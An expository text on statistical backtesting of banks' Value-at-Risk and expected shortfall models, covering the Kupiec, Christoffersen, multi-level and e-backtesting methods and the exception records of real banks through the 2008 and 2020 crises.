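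### Kupiec's test

A Federal Reserve discussion paper had examined the problem shortly before the Committee issued its rule. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed what is now the standard statistical test of an exception count, the proportion-of-failures test. It compares how well two explanations fit the record. One is the bank's claim that exceptions have a probability of *p*, here 1%. The other is that the true probability equals the share of exceptions in the record, *x* out of *T* days, which is the value that fits best. The test statistic is:

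$$LR = 2\ln\left[\frac{(1-\hat{p})^{T-x}\,\hat{p}^{\,x}}{(1-p)^{T-x}\,p^{\,x}}\right], \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{x}{T}$$

If the share of exceptions is exactly 1%, the two explanations are the same and the statistic is zero. It grows as the share moves away from 1% in either direction. With a large sample and an accurate model, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Testers usually reject the model when the statistic is above 3.84.

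Five exceptions in 250 days is an observed rate of 2%, compared with the expected 1%. In Kupiec's likelihood-ratio test, the five exceptions contribute 5 × ln(0.02/0.01) = 3.47, and the other 245 days contribute 245 × ln(0.98/0.99) = −2.49. Doubling their sum of 0.98 gives a test statistic of 1.96, well below the 5% critical value of 3.84. The test therefore does not reject the model, although five exceptions put the bank in the yellow zone under the traffic-light rule. Six exceptions give 3.56, which still passes, but seven give 5.50, which fails, and ten give 12.96.

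A bank with no exceptions also fails the test. The formula then contains the logarithm of zero and is undefined if taken literally, as Campbell noted, but the usual convention counts that term as zero, which gives a statistic of 5.03. In simulations with 250 days of data, Lopez (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, found that the 3.84 threshold rejects accurate models 9.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate is this high because, according to the binomial table, an accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%. Most of the false alarms are therefore banks that appear too cautious, and a supervisor worried about too little capital can ignore those.

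The chi-squared value is a poor guide here because it relies on a large-sample approximation that requires a large expected number of exceptions, and an accurate model is expected to produce only 2.5 in 250 days. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) makes the same point about the Basel count, which does not approach a normal distribution when the expected number of exceptions stays small.

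Kupiec's main finding was that the test has low power. According to Campbell, one year of data gives it only a 65% chance of detecting a bank that reports a 97% VaR as a 99% VaR, and two years raise this to roughly 90%. Campbell gives the 65% figure for a threshold of eight exceptions, but this looks like a slip. Over the 255 days that Campbell uses for a year, a threshold of seven gives 65%. With a threshold of eight, the chance is slightly less than half, judging by the Committee's table.

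Smaller faults are even harder to detect. Lopez simulated a thousand 250-day samples of normally distributed returns and applied the test to models that assumed too little variance. When a model assumed half the true variance, which makes VaR 29% too low, the test rejected it 97% of the time. When a model assumed three quarters of the true variance, VaR was 13% too low and the test rejected it only 30% of the time. A bank could therefore understate its risk by 13% for several years before this test was likely to reject its model.

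Kupiec also proposed a test for supervisors who don't want to wait for a year of data. The time-between-failures test rejects a model if the wait before an exception is too short or implausibly long. With the 3.84 threshold, a 99% VaR model is rejected if its first exception comes within six days. An accurate model has about a 6% chance of being rejected this way, compared with 17% for a model that actually covers only 97% of days, so the test usually misses the flawed model.

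*Measuring Traded Market Risk*, a 1997 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, applied both tests to the trading portfolios of an Australian bank. In the foreign exchange portfolio, the first exception came on day 4, and the time-between-failures test immediately rejected the model. But the portfolio had five exceptions over the full 653 days, and the proportion-of-failures test did not reject the model. According to the paper, both tests lose power as the confidence level rises, which makes models of events much rarer than one day in a hundred even harder to test.

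### When the assumptions behind the table fail

All these figures assume that the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) sets out the two conditions this requires. Every day must have the stated chance of an exception, and an exception on one day must not change the chance of one on another day. Real banks don't meet either condition exactly.

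Even an honest bank in a market that never changes can have losses above its 99% VaR on more than 1% of days, because it has to estimate VaR from a limited sample. Suppose it uses historical simulation and takes the third largest loss of the last 250 days. If tomorrow resembles those days, tomorrow's loss is equally likely to take any rank among the 251, so the chance that it is among the three largest is 3 in 251, or about 1.2%. Pitera and Schmidt (2020), in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, used software that places the estimate between the third and fourth largest losses, and found in simulations that losses exceeded it on about 1.35% of days. A bank with that rate leaves the green zone in about 25% of years, compared with roughly 10% for a bank that knew the true distribution.

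Whether these count as false alarms depends partly on the definition. The bank's VaR is a little too low on average, so the test is responding to a real shortfall, but the cause is a shortage of data rather than carelessness or bad faith. A supervisor who takes the 10.8% in the table as the failure rate for banks that correctly follow a standard method will be too suspicious of them.

The second condition matters more in a crisis. Suppose a model has exceptions on 1% of days, as it should, but they always come in pairs on consecutive days. A year then contains an average of 1.25 pairs instead of 2.5 separate exceptions, and its 250 days contain roughly as much information as 125 independent ones. If the pairs are independent of each other, the chance of leaving the green zone, which now takes three pairs, rises from 10.8% to about 13%. The chance of reaching the red zone rises far more, from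 one in 4,000 to about one in 110. Pairing also makes an inaccurate model harder to detect. A model with 98% coverage stays green in about 54% of years instead of 44%.

Longer runs distort the results further. If exceptions came only in runs of five, one bad week would put a bank in the yellow zone, and a model with average coverage of 99% would leave the green zone in about 39% of years.

This is why the Committee allowed some leniency after a sudden change in markets, when ten exceptions may all have one cause. But clustering can also be a sign of a flawed model. If an exception today makes another more likely tomorrow, tomorrow's VaR should be higher. A model that does not raise it understates tomorrow's risk, even if it produces the right number of exceptions over the year. Counting exceptions is a poor way to detect this flaw. Lopez simulated returns whose volatility rose and fell, and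 tested a model that always assumed the long-run average variance. Kupiec's test rejected the model in only 21% of samples.

The traffic-light rule also ignores the order of the exceptions and the size of the losses. Campbell pointed out that four exceptions in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, because consecutive losses give a bank less chance to recover. Yet the Basel rule raises the capital multiplier for the bank with eight exceptions and leaves the bank with four in the green zone.

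## Can better statistical tests get more from the same data?

The traffic-light approach counts exceptions but does not use their dates or the sizes of the losses. Both are already on record, so a supervisor could use them without waiting for more data.

The size of losses matters most for a trader who sells insurance against a market crash. Suppose the trader collects a premium of $300,000 a day, and each day carries a 0.5% chance of a crash that costs $50 million. The trader makes money on 99.5% of days, so the 99% VaR is minus $300,000, which represents a gain. This figure is correct, and doubling the position would appear to improve it to minus $600,000.

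Each crash counts as an exception, but crashes average only 1.25 a year, half the average number of exceptions for an accurate 99% model. The chance of four or fewer in 250 days is 99.1%, so the bank almost always stays in the green zone. It would stay there just as often if a crash cost $500 million. Expected shortfall, however, depends on the size of the crash. The worst 2.5% of days are the 0.5% with a crash and another 2% with the usual premium. The average loss over those days is $9.8 million, or $99.8 million with the larger crash.

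However, about 29% of years contain no crash, and the record for such a year is 250 identical gains. No test can determine from that record whether a crash would cost $50 million or $500 million, because better tests can only extract more information from losses that have already happened.

### Testing whether exceptions cluster

Christoffersen's independence test, published in 1998, looks for clustering by comparing how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows a quiet day. Write $n_{01}$ for the number of quiet days followed by an exception, $n_{11}$ for the number of exceptions followed by another, and $n_{00}$ and $n_{10}$ for the days of each kind followed by a quiet day. The two rates are $\pi_{01} = n_{01}/(n_{00}+n_{01})$ and $\pi_{11} = n_{11}/(n_{10}+n_{11})$, and $\pi$ is the overall rate. The test statistic is:

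$$LR_{\text{ind}} = 2\ln\left[\frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}\right]$$

As in Kupiec's test, a value above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level.

For example, a bank might have four exceptions in 250 days, two of them on consecutive days. The year contains 249 pairs of neighbouring days, with $n_{11}=1$, $n_{10}=3$, $n_{01}=3$ and $n_{00}=242$. One of the four exceptions (25%) was followed by another the next day, compared with three of the 245 quiet days (1.2%). The statistic is 4.11, so the test rejects a model that the traffic-light rule leaves in the green zone.

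Christoffersen also proposed a test of conditional coverage, which checks whether the exceptions have both the right frequency and no pattern. It adds Kupiec's statistic to the independence statistic and compares the sum with 5.99.

| Four exceptions in 250 days | Frequency (reject above 3.84) | Independence (reject above 3.84) | Both (reject above 5.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
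| Two on consecutive days | 0.77 | 4.11 | 4.88 |
| All on consecutive days | 0.77 | 23.49 | 24.26 |
| On every other day for a week and a half | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

A bank with four consecutive exceptions fails by a wide margin, which answers Campbell's complaint that the Basel count leaves such a bank in the green zone. But in the second row, the bank fails the independence test and passes the combined one, because a normal frequency of exceptions dilutes the evidence of clustering. Moving one exception by a day would lower the independence statistic from 4.11 to 0.13. The independence test compares each day only with the next, so it cannot distinguish four exceptions on alternate days within seven trading days from four spread over the year.

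Later tests use exceptions from further back. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004) used the waiting times between exceptions, which should not bunch. The dynamic quantile test, based on work by Engle and Manganelli (2004), uses a regression. Its dependent variable equals 0.99 on days with an exception and −0.01 on other days, and its predictors are the exceptions of previous days and the VaR forecast. If the model is right, nothing the bank knew the evening before should help predict this variable, so every coefficient should be close to zero. The test can detect the alternating pattern, as well as a model whose exceptions come mostly when its VaR is low. But it estimates several coefficients from a handful of exceptions, so it depends more on a long record than the simpler tests do.

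### Testing more of the forecast than one point

A bank that calculates VaR usually forecasts the whole distribution of possible results, and VaR is one point on it. For each day, the bank can calculate the probability that its forecast gave to a loss smaller than the one that occurred. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform. Its value is 0.5 for a result at the forecast's median and 0.999 for a loss that, according to the forecast, would be exceeded once in a thousand days. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

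Berkowitz (2001) turned this into a test of the tail. It converts each value into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), groups everything below a chosen level, such as 97.5%, into a single category, and tests whether the rest fit that curve. A loss at the 99.1% point becomes 2.37 and one at the 99.99% point becomes 3.72, whereas the exception count treats the two losses alike.

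Kratz and colleagues proposed something between this test and the simple count. They take VaR at several levels at once and count how many losses fall between each level and the next. With four levels, these are 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. Under a correct model, 0.625% of days, or about 1.6 a year, fall in each of the bands above 97.5%. The average of the four VaR figures also roughly approximates expected shortfall. For normally distributed losses, the average is 2.19 standard deviations, while the true 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. As the number of levels grows, their likelihood-ratio version becomes Berkowitz's test.

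They compared these tests in 10,000 simulated samples. The bank always assumed normally distributed losses and had the right mean and variance, but in most cases the true losses came from a distribution with fatter tails. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each test rejected the bank's model. The results in the last column, with 64 levels, are close to what Berkowitz's test would achieve.

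| True losses | Days | Count at 99% | 8 levels | 64 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (model accurate) | 250 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| | 1,000 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Student's *t*, 5 degrees of freedom | 250 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 33.7 |
| | 1,000 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 80.5 |
| Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 250 | 13.5 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
| | 1,000 | 22.3 | 87.7 | 96.8 |
| Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom, skewed towards losses | 250 | 31.2 | 46.5 | 65.4 |
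| | 1,000 | 66.2 | 95.3 | 99.2 |

The gain is large, especially over four years. True expected shortfall is 17% above the bank's figure with five degrees of freedom and 24% above it with three, yet the exception count rejects the model less often with three. Most of the extra risk lies so far out in the tail that it hardly changes the number of exceptions.

Some of the gap in the one-year rows comes from the choice of cut-off. The count in the table rejects a model at six exceptions. With a cut-off of five, where the Basel yellow zone begins, it caught the three faulty models in 32%, 27% and 49% of samples, but it also rejected about 10.5% of accurate models. At the Basel cut-off, the count is about as sensitive to the mildest fault as the test with 64 levels, but it raises nearly twice as many false alarms.

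The simplest version of the idea, an ordinary chi-squared test on four levels, did no better than the count on one year of data. It caught 14%, 14% and 29% of the faulty models. Much of the power in the last two columns comes from fitting a smooth curve through all the bands instead of treating each band separately.

Kratz and colleagues also applied the eight-level test to forty years of the S&P 500, an index of large American shares. For 2008 to 2011, one model had 15 exceptions at the 99% level where about 10 were expected, and the simple count test did not reject it. But 48 losses exceeded the 97.5% VaR, against an expected 25, and 14 of them fell in a single band that should have held about three, so the eight-level test firmly rejected the model.

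These tests ignore the order of the days. In a simulation with changing volatility, Kratz and colleagues included a forecaster who used the right kind of tail but the wrong rule for updating volatility. Over 1,000 days, the likelihood-ratio test detected the error about 31% of the time, whether it used one level or 64. A supervisor concerned about models that adjust slowly to changes in volatility still needs a test of when exceptions occur.

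### Can anyone backtest expected shortfall?

Expected shortfall would reveal the insurance seller's risk, but its forecasts are harder to check than VaR forecasts. Each day's loss either exceeds VaR or doesn't, whereas expected shortfall is an average over bad days, so no single day's loss can confirm or contradict a forecast of it.

In 2011 Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable, which seemed to make matters worse. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the honest forecast the best score on average. Squared error does this for a mean. For a 99% VaR, a supervisor can give 99 penalty points for every million by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 1 point for every million by which it falls short. Raising the forecast slightly then reduces the penalty by 99 points per million if there is an exception and adds 1 point per million otherwise. The two balance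 on average exactly when the chance of an exception is 1%.

A small example shows why. Portfolio A loses $10 million every day, so its 97.5% expected shortfall is $10 million. Portfolio B loses $20 million on 1.25% of days and nothing otherwise. Half of its worst 2.5% of days are losses of $20 million and half are zeros, so its expected shortfall is also $10 million. Now suppose a coin toss after the forecast decides which portfolio the bank holds. The chance of losing $20 million is 0.625%, the rest of the worst 2.5% are losses of $10 million, and expected shortfall is $12.5 million. A scoring rule that works must give a forecast of $10 million a better expected score than one of $12.5 million for both A and B. A forecast's expected score for the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for A and B, so any rule that gets both portfolios right will also score $10 million better for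 the coin toss, where the right answer is $12.5 million.

Gneiting doubted, for this reason, that expected shortfall could be backtested at all. Acerbi and Szekely replied in 2014 that a supervisor does not need a scoring rule, because scoring rules are for ranking rival forecasters, while a backtest is used to check one bank's forecasts against that bank's outcomes. Pitera and Schmidt add that regulatory backtests test for understated risk, while comparisons based on scoring rules also penalise overstated risk.

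Acerbi and Szekely also backed ­their reply with working tests.

 Kratz and colleagues described a consensus forming around this position by 2016. One of the tests adds up the losses that exceed the 97.5% VaR, each divided by that day's expected shortfall forecast (ES):

$$Z = 1 - \frac{1}{0.025\,T}\sum_{t:\,L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t}\frac{L_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}$$

If the forecasts are right, *Z* averages zero, and it turns negative when losses are too many or too large. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of 10 million and an expected shortfall of 12 million all year. It has six losses above VaR, of 10.5, 11, 11.5, 12, 13 and 14 million, which give a *Z* of 0.04. If the largest loss had been 59 million, *Z* would be −0.56, with the same number of exceptions. To judge whether −0.56 could be due to chance, the tester simulates thousands of years from the bank's own forecast distribution and counts how often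 *Z* falls that low.

Fissler and Ziegel (2016) later qualified Gneiting's result by showing that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair. A supervisor can therefore rank forecasters who report both figures.

Testing expected shortfall without a VaR figure is harder. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, point out that counting the days on which losses exceed expected shortfall itself brings back the original problem, because the largest losses can grow without becoming more frequent. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, introduced what they describe as the first tests that need only expected shortfall forecasts. Their method estimates the missing quantile by regression, and errors in that estimate can distort the test result.

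Recent work has not solved the small-sample problem. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) tests forecasts that draw on many predictors. In one set of simulations, its test rejected accurate models between 7% and 15.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The test also had little power to detect errors unrelated to the features it checks.

### Betting against the bank

All the tests so far assume that the supervisor fixes the number of days in advance. In practice, supervisors test again every quarter, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) introduces a method that allows for repeated testing by treating the backtest as a series of bets against the bank's forecasts.

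The supervisor starts with one imaginary dollar. Each evening the bank reports its VaR and expected shortfall, and the supervisor stakes part of the money on tickets that cost a dollar each. The next day, each ticket pays:

$$e = \frac{\max(L - \mathrm{VaR},\,0)}{0.025\,(\mathrm{ES} - \mathrm{VaR})}$$

Suppose a bank reports a VaR of 10 million and an expected shortfall of 12 million. A $1 ticket pays $20 for every million by which the day's loss exceeds 10 million, and nothing otherwise. If the bank is right, losses exceed VaR on 2.5% of days, by an average of 2 million. The ticket then pays an average of $40 on one day in forty, or $1 per day overall, so the supervisor cannot expect to profit. If losses beyond VaR are larger than the bank says, the average payout is more than $1 and the supervisor's money tends to grow.

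Suppose the supervisor always stakes 1% of the money. A quiet day multiplies the money by 0.99, and a loss of 12 million multiplies it by 1.39. After a year with six losses of 12 million, about what the bank forecast, the dollar shrinks to 62 cents. If the six losses are 14 million each, the dollar grows to $2.83 after one year and to almost $23 after three such years.

These winnings measure the evidence against the bank. If the forecasts are sound, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting lasts (Ville's inequality). The supervisor can therefore check the total as often as they like and stop and act on it on any day. The traffic-light rule has no similar guarantee, since most accurate banks leave the green zone at some point in a decade.

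The guarantee holds only if the supervisor chooses each stake before seeing the day's result and the reported VaR is correct. Wang and Yu show that replacing a missing VaR with an estimate breaks the guarantee, because any error in the estimate makes the ticket's expected winnings too high, even when the expected shortfall is right. They instead calculate the total winnings for every plausible VaR and keep the lowest, which requires an assumption about how volatility changes over time.

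### How many days the bets need

In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (September 2026) worked out how long a supervisor would have to keep betting. They found the $20 target stricter than necessary and recommend a lower one. For a 5% false-alarm rate, they use $3.50, following a rule of thumb from Shafer (2021). In simulations of 1,000 days with accurate forecasts, the money reached $3.50 in 3.7% of runs with normally distributed losses and 3.1% with fat-tailed ones. The lower target gives up the mathematical guarantee, but the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in these simulations.

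The table shows how many trading days the tests needed for an 80% chance of detecting a bank whose VaR and expected shortfall were both too low by the same proportion. The fat-tailed losses follow Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom.

| Forecasts too low by | Normal losses, 95% level | Normal losses, 99% level | Fat-tailed losses, 95% level | Fat-tailed losses, 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
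| 30% | 92 | 147 | 175 | 465 |
| 20% | 197 | 384 | 491 | 1,371 |
| 10% | 974 | 1,708 | 2,446 | over 6,000 |

With fat-tailed losses and a 99% level, a supervisor needs about five and a half years to catch a bank that understates its risk by a fifth, and more than 24 years if the error is a tenth. Detection is faster at the 95% level because five times as many days provide information. The wait depends mainly on how far the bank understates expected shortfall, and a correct VaR makes little difference. If the bank has the right 99% VaR but halves the gap between VaR and expected shortfall, its expected shortfall is about 12% too low for the fat-tailed losses, and detection takes 4,406 days, or nearly 18 years.

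E-backtesting therefore does not save time where counting exceptions already works. With normal losses, a 99% VaR that is 20% too low produces exceptions on 3.1% of days. A test that rejects at six exceptions catches this about 80% of the time in 250 days, while e-backtesting needs 384 days. But e-backtesting lets the supervisor check the results every day, and it gives large losses more weight.

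The choice of stakes also matters. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated losses whose volatility rose and fell over 500 days while the bank's forecast stayed fixed. With stakes based on the whole past record, the total reached $3.50 within 1,000 days in 36% of runs. With stakes based on the latest 50 days, it did so in 65%, because those stakes grew while the bank was understating its risk and shrank when it wasn't.

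Oestmann and Dickhaus also prove that no number of days is enough for every case. For any length of record, and any multiple by which the bank understates expected shortfall, there is some pattern of losses for which the understatement will probably go undetected. They use the example of a portfolio that almost never has a bad day but loses an enormous amount when it does, like the insurance seller's position but with a rarer crash.

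The original insurance seller is easier to catch, but only after a crash. Suppose the bank correctly reports a 97.5% VaR of minus $300,000 but claims an expected shortfall of $1 million when the truth is $9.8 million. A single $50 million crash makes each ticket pay about $1,550, so a supervisor who had staked 1% would end up with more than 16 times the original money. The exception count leaves the green zone only after five crashes. But a supervisor who sets stakes from past winnings would win nothing from the first crash, because no ticket would have paid before it and the stake would still be zero.

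### What banks would have to report

Tests of the timing of exceptions are worth running because they need almost no extra data. Christoffersen's test uses only the dates of the exceptions, which supervisors already have, and the dynamic quantile test also uses the daily VaR figures. With only one year of data, however, the result can depend on a single day.

Tests of the tail offer the largest gain in power, but they require more from the bank. A multi-level test needs four or eight VaR figures a day instead of one. Berkowitz's test needs only one probability a day, but the bank must calculate it from a complete forecast of the tail, and many banks don't have a good one. With historical simulation over 250 days, a loss larger than any in the window gets a probability of 100%, which has no corresponding point on the normal curve. In an unchanging market this happens about once a year. When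 Kratz and colleagues tested a bank using this method on 1,000 days of normally distributed losses, the likelihood-ratio test rejected it 7% of the time with four levels and 68% with 64. The bank's tail estimates were poor, but a supervisor who adopted the 64-level test would in effect ban a standard method.

Acerbi and Szekely's test needs VaR, expected shortfall and a tail distribution to simulate from. E-backtesting needs only VaR, expected shortfall and the day's result, but the bank has to file its forecasts before the result is known. A supervisor who receives them at the end of the quarter has to trust that nobody revised them.

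A supervisor with one year of data could sensibly supplement the exception count by testing VaR at eight levels and checking the timing of exceptions. Basel's test still relies on VaR exceptions, even though expected shortfall now determines modelled capital. The added tests would help most with banks whose records already include bad days, which excludes many banks that sell crash insurance, since they can go years without a bad day.

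## What have exception counts shown at real banks?

In calm years, large banks have usually had far fewer exceptions than an accurate 99% VaR would produce. In crises they have had far more, most of them within weeks or months of each other.

### Almost no exceptions in calm years

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) provided the first direct evidence on the VaR models that banks actually used. It examined daily VaR figures and trading results from six large American banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. Over the combined 3,640 trading days, accurate models would have averaged about 36 exceptions. The banks had 16, and 14 of those came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. On the other 3,255 days, the banks had two exceptions, while accurate models would have averaged about 33.

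Canadian banks had even fewer exceptions. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) extracted daily figures from the annual reports of Canada's six largest commercial banks and found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, against an expected 74. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. If trading results were normally distributed, an exception rate that low would mean that VaR was about 50% too high. The paper's own estimates of the overstatement ranged from 19% to 79%, depending on the bank.

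It is odd for banks to overstate VaR, because a higher VaR requires them to hold more capital. Deliberate caution may be part of the reason. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, pointed out that supervisors penalize a bank for having too many exceptions but not for having too few. But overstating VaR can raise the capital requirement by more than the penalties would. A VaR that is 50% too high raises the requirement by 50% every year, while the worst possible backtest raises it by a third. A bank would need some other reason to avoid exceptions, such as the embarrassment of reporting them or the fear of losing approval for its model.

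Banks can also inflate VaR by adding up separate risks. Suppose a bank has a VaR of 8 million on its shares and 6 million on its currencies, and the two move independently. If results are normally distributed, total VaR is 10 million (the square root of 8² + 6²), because the worst days for shares are seldom the worst days for currencies. A bank that adds the two figures reports 14 million and will have an exception about once in seven years. Berkowitz and O'Brien noted that the rules required this addition when a bank calculated VaR separately for each major category of risk, and that several of the most conservative banks used it extensively. Perignon and colleagues also attributed inflated VaR to underestimated diversification, along with extreme caution.

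Fee income can hide exceptions even when VaR is accurate. Across the six American banks, daily profit averaged about 0.6 standard deviations of daily results. If all of that profit came from fees and results were otherwise normally distributed, losses would exceed an accurate VaR on 0.18% of days instead of 1%. That would be about six exceptions in the 3,255 calmer days, close to the two that occurred.

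Fees can't fully explain the low counts, however. At three of the six banks, VaR averaged between 4.4 and 5.6 standard deviations of daily results. The 99% VaR of a normal distribution is only 2.3 standard deviations, so those banks overstated their risk. At the other three, VaR averaged between 1.7 and 1.9 standard deviations, so income that VaR leaves out is the more likely reason for their low counts.

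### What fees and intraday trading do to the count

Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, looked for this effect across many more banks. They call a trading result contaminated if it includes fees or intraday trading, since the VaR forecast covers neither. They collected 714 annual reports for 2005 to 2008 from 189 of the world's largest commercial banks. Fewer than 6% of the banks used uncontaminated results in their backtests. About 70% included both fees and intraday trading, or did not say that they had removed them.

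| Results used in the backtest | Average exceptions a year | Average days with a loss | Outside the green zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.12 | 122 | 23.5% |
| Including fees and intraday trading | 2.14 | 65 | 10.8% |
| All banks | 3.18 | 84 | about 15% |

The clean group seems to have been very small. Its averages are consistent with only 17 annual reports, four of them outside the green zone, and 104 exceptions in total. Since more than three quarters of the group had four exceptions or fewer, the rest must have averaged at least 13, so a few very bad years account for much of the difference. But after allowing for differences in size, riskiness, country and year, Frésard and colleagues still found about 1.7 times as many exceptions at banks with clean results as at the others.

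Their estimate of the effect on capital is harder to accept. They calculated that clean data would raise an average bank's market risk requirement by about 17%, because six exceptions bring a multiplier of 3.50 instead of 3. But most banks with clean data were in the green zone, where the multiplier stays at 3. Even if all the others had the maximum multiplier of 4, the group's average would be 3.24. The average for banks that included fees and intraday trading would be at least 3.04, so clean data would raise the average requirement by at most about 7%.

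La Caixa, a large Spanish bank, published both counts, which allows a comparison unaffected by differences between banks. In 2007 it had eight exceptions with clean results and three with contaminated ones. In 2008 it had five with clean results and nine with contaminated ones. Fees removed exceptions in 2007, but in 2008 volatile intraday trading added more than fees removed. Hendricks and Hirtle had defended the use of contaminated results by arguing that the bias has no clear direction. At La Caixa the direction changed from one year to the next, but across the whole sample, contaminated results produced fewer exceptions.

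In simulations by Frésard and colleagues, an accurate model tested on clean data was in the green zone 89% of the time. Adding a steady daily profit of a tenth of a standard deviation raised this to 96%, while adding random intraday results that increased the variance by a fifth lowered it to 45%.

### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large American banks through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' average VaR was roughly twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days, and most had almost no exceptions. From June 2007, three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. In a 250-day year, these rates would mean between 7 and 25 exceptions.

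Yet over the whole record, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%, because the quiet years offset the crisis. A bank with no exceptions for four years and twelve in the fifth has 99% coverage over the five years and passes Kupiec's test, even though its VaR may have been too high in each of the first four years and too low in the last.

At the two worst banks, VaR during the crisis averaged less than 30% of the level that their daily losses exceeded on 1% of days. The traffic-light penalty is far too small to correct an error of that size. If VaR is 30% of what it should be, even the maximum multiplier of 4 produces capital of only 1.2 times the correct VaR, well below the intended minimum of 3 times.

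The main fault was that VaR reacted slowly to changes in the market. The five banks used price histories of one to five years and added new data with an average delay of about a month. Three of them used standard historical simulation, which also responds weakly to a sudden change. In the earlier example, the three largest losses were 16, 12 and 10 million, and VaR was the third largest, 10 million. If the portfolio now loses 17 million in a day, the third largest loss becomes 12 million, so VaR rises by only a fifth, however volatile the markets have become.

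A GARCH model reacts faster because it revises its estimate of volatility after every day's result:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t^2 + \beta\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the forecast variance, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the day's result and its expected value, and $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from past data. If $\alpha$ is 0.29, $\beta$ is 0.59, $\omega$ is 0.12 and volatility has been at its usual level of 1, a loss of four times that level raises the variance to 0.12 + 0.29 × 16 + 0.59 × 1 = 5.35, and volatility to 2.3. VaR more than doubles overnight, then falls again if quiet days follow.

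O'Brien and Szerszen estimated GARCH models from each bank's past trading results, without information about its positions. In the crisis, these simple models still had too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks' own models, and the exceptions did not cluster. The banks' daily results therefore contained enough information to improve their VaR, although historical simulation with the same results did much worse than GARCH.

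Berkowitz and O'Brien had made a similar comparison for 1998. In the three months after July, GARCH forecasts rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks with exceptions, while the banks' own VaR figures changed by between −20% and +30%. The GARCH forecasts still had more exceptions in those months, 20 compared with the banks' 14, because they started from a much lower VaR. Over the whole period, the GARCH models had exceptions on 1.2% of days, close to the target.

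A GARCH model of this kind cannot fully replace a bank's own model. It cannot identify which positions carry the risk, and O'Brien and Szerszen found that it overreacted to single large losses. At the three better banks, the bank's VaR better predicted how much the next day's result would vary, probably because it took account of current positions.

Individual trading businesses have the same problem with timing. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2011) used at least two years of daily results from each of four business lines at one international bank. According to O'Brien and Szerszen, VaR for these businesses helped predict the next day's volatility, but some of the VaR figures were inaccurate. Frésard and colleagues report that the volatility estimates from this research are highly persistent. A shock to variance fades by only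 about 5% each day, so it takes nearly three weeks of trading to fade by half. If VaR takes months to catch up with changes in volatility, exceptions will cluster.

### Fifty-seven exceptions in one quarter

In the first quarter of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached Europe and America, nine of the largest American banks had 57 exceptions in total. Accurate models would have produced between five and six on average across all nine banks. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, collected the banks' own data on the days with exceptions and put the hypothetical losses at $6.3 billion. Credit and interest-rate positions lost the most, but no single market was responsible.

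The market moves were extreme even by the standards of 2008. The S&P 500 fell 12% in one day, whereas a 6% fall was enough to rank among the worst 1% of days from 2007 to 2009. The VIX, an index of expected share price volatility, rose almost 25 points in a day, while a 7-point rise was enough to rank among the largest 1% in the earlier crisis.

However, most of these banks made money on trading overall, because clients traded so heavily in March that profits on new positions exceeded losses on old ones. Under the 1996 US rule, which used actual results, many of these exceptions would probably not have counted.

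Abboud and colleagues tested whether better models would have worked by running several simple ones on an equal mix of American shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The last column shows the multiplier for a bank with that many exceptions and no others in the year.

| Model | Exceptions, January to March 2020 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GARCH, updated daily | 6 | 3.50 |
| GARCH, constants fixed at their 2019 values | 9 | 3.85 |
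| Historical simulation | 9 | 3.85 |
| Historical simulation, data a week late | 9 | 3.85 |
| GARCH, constants fixed at their 2019 values and data a week late | 11 | 4.00 |

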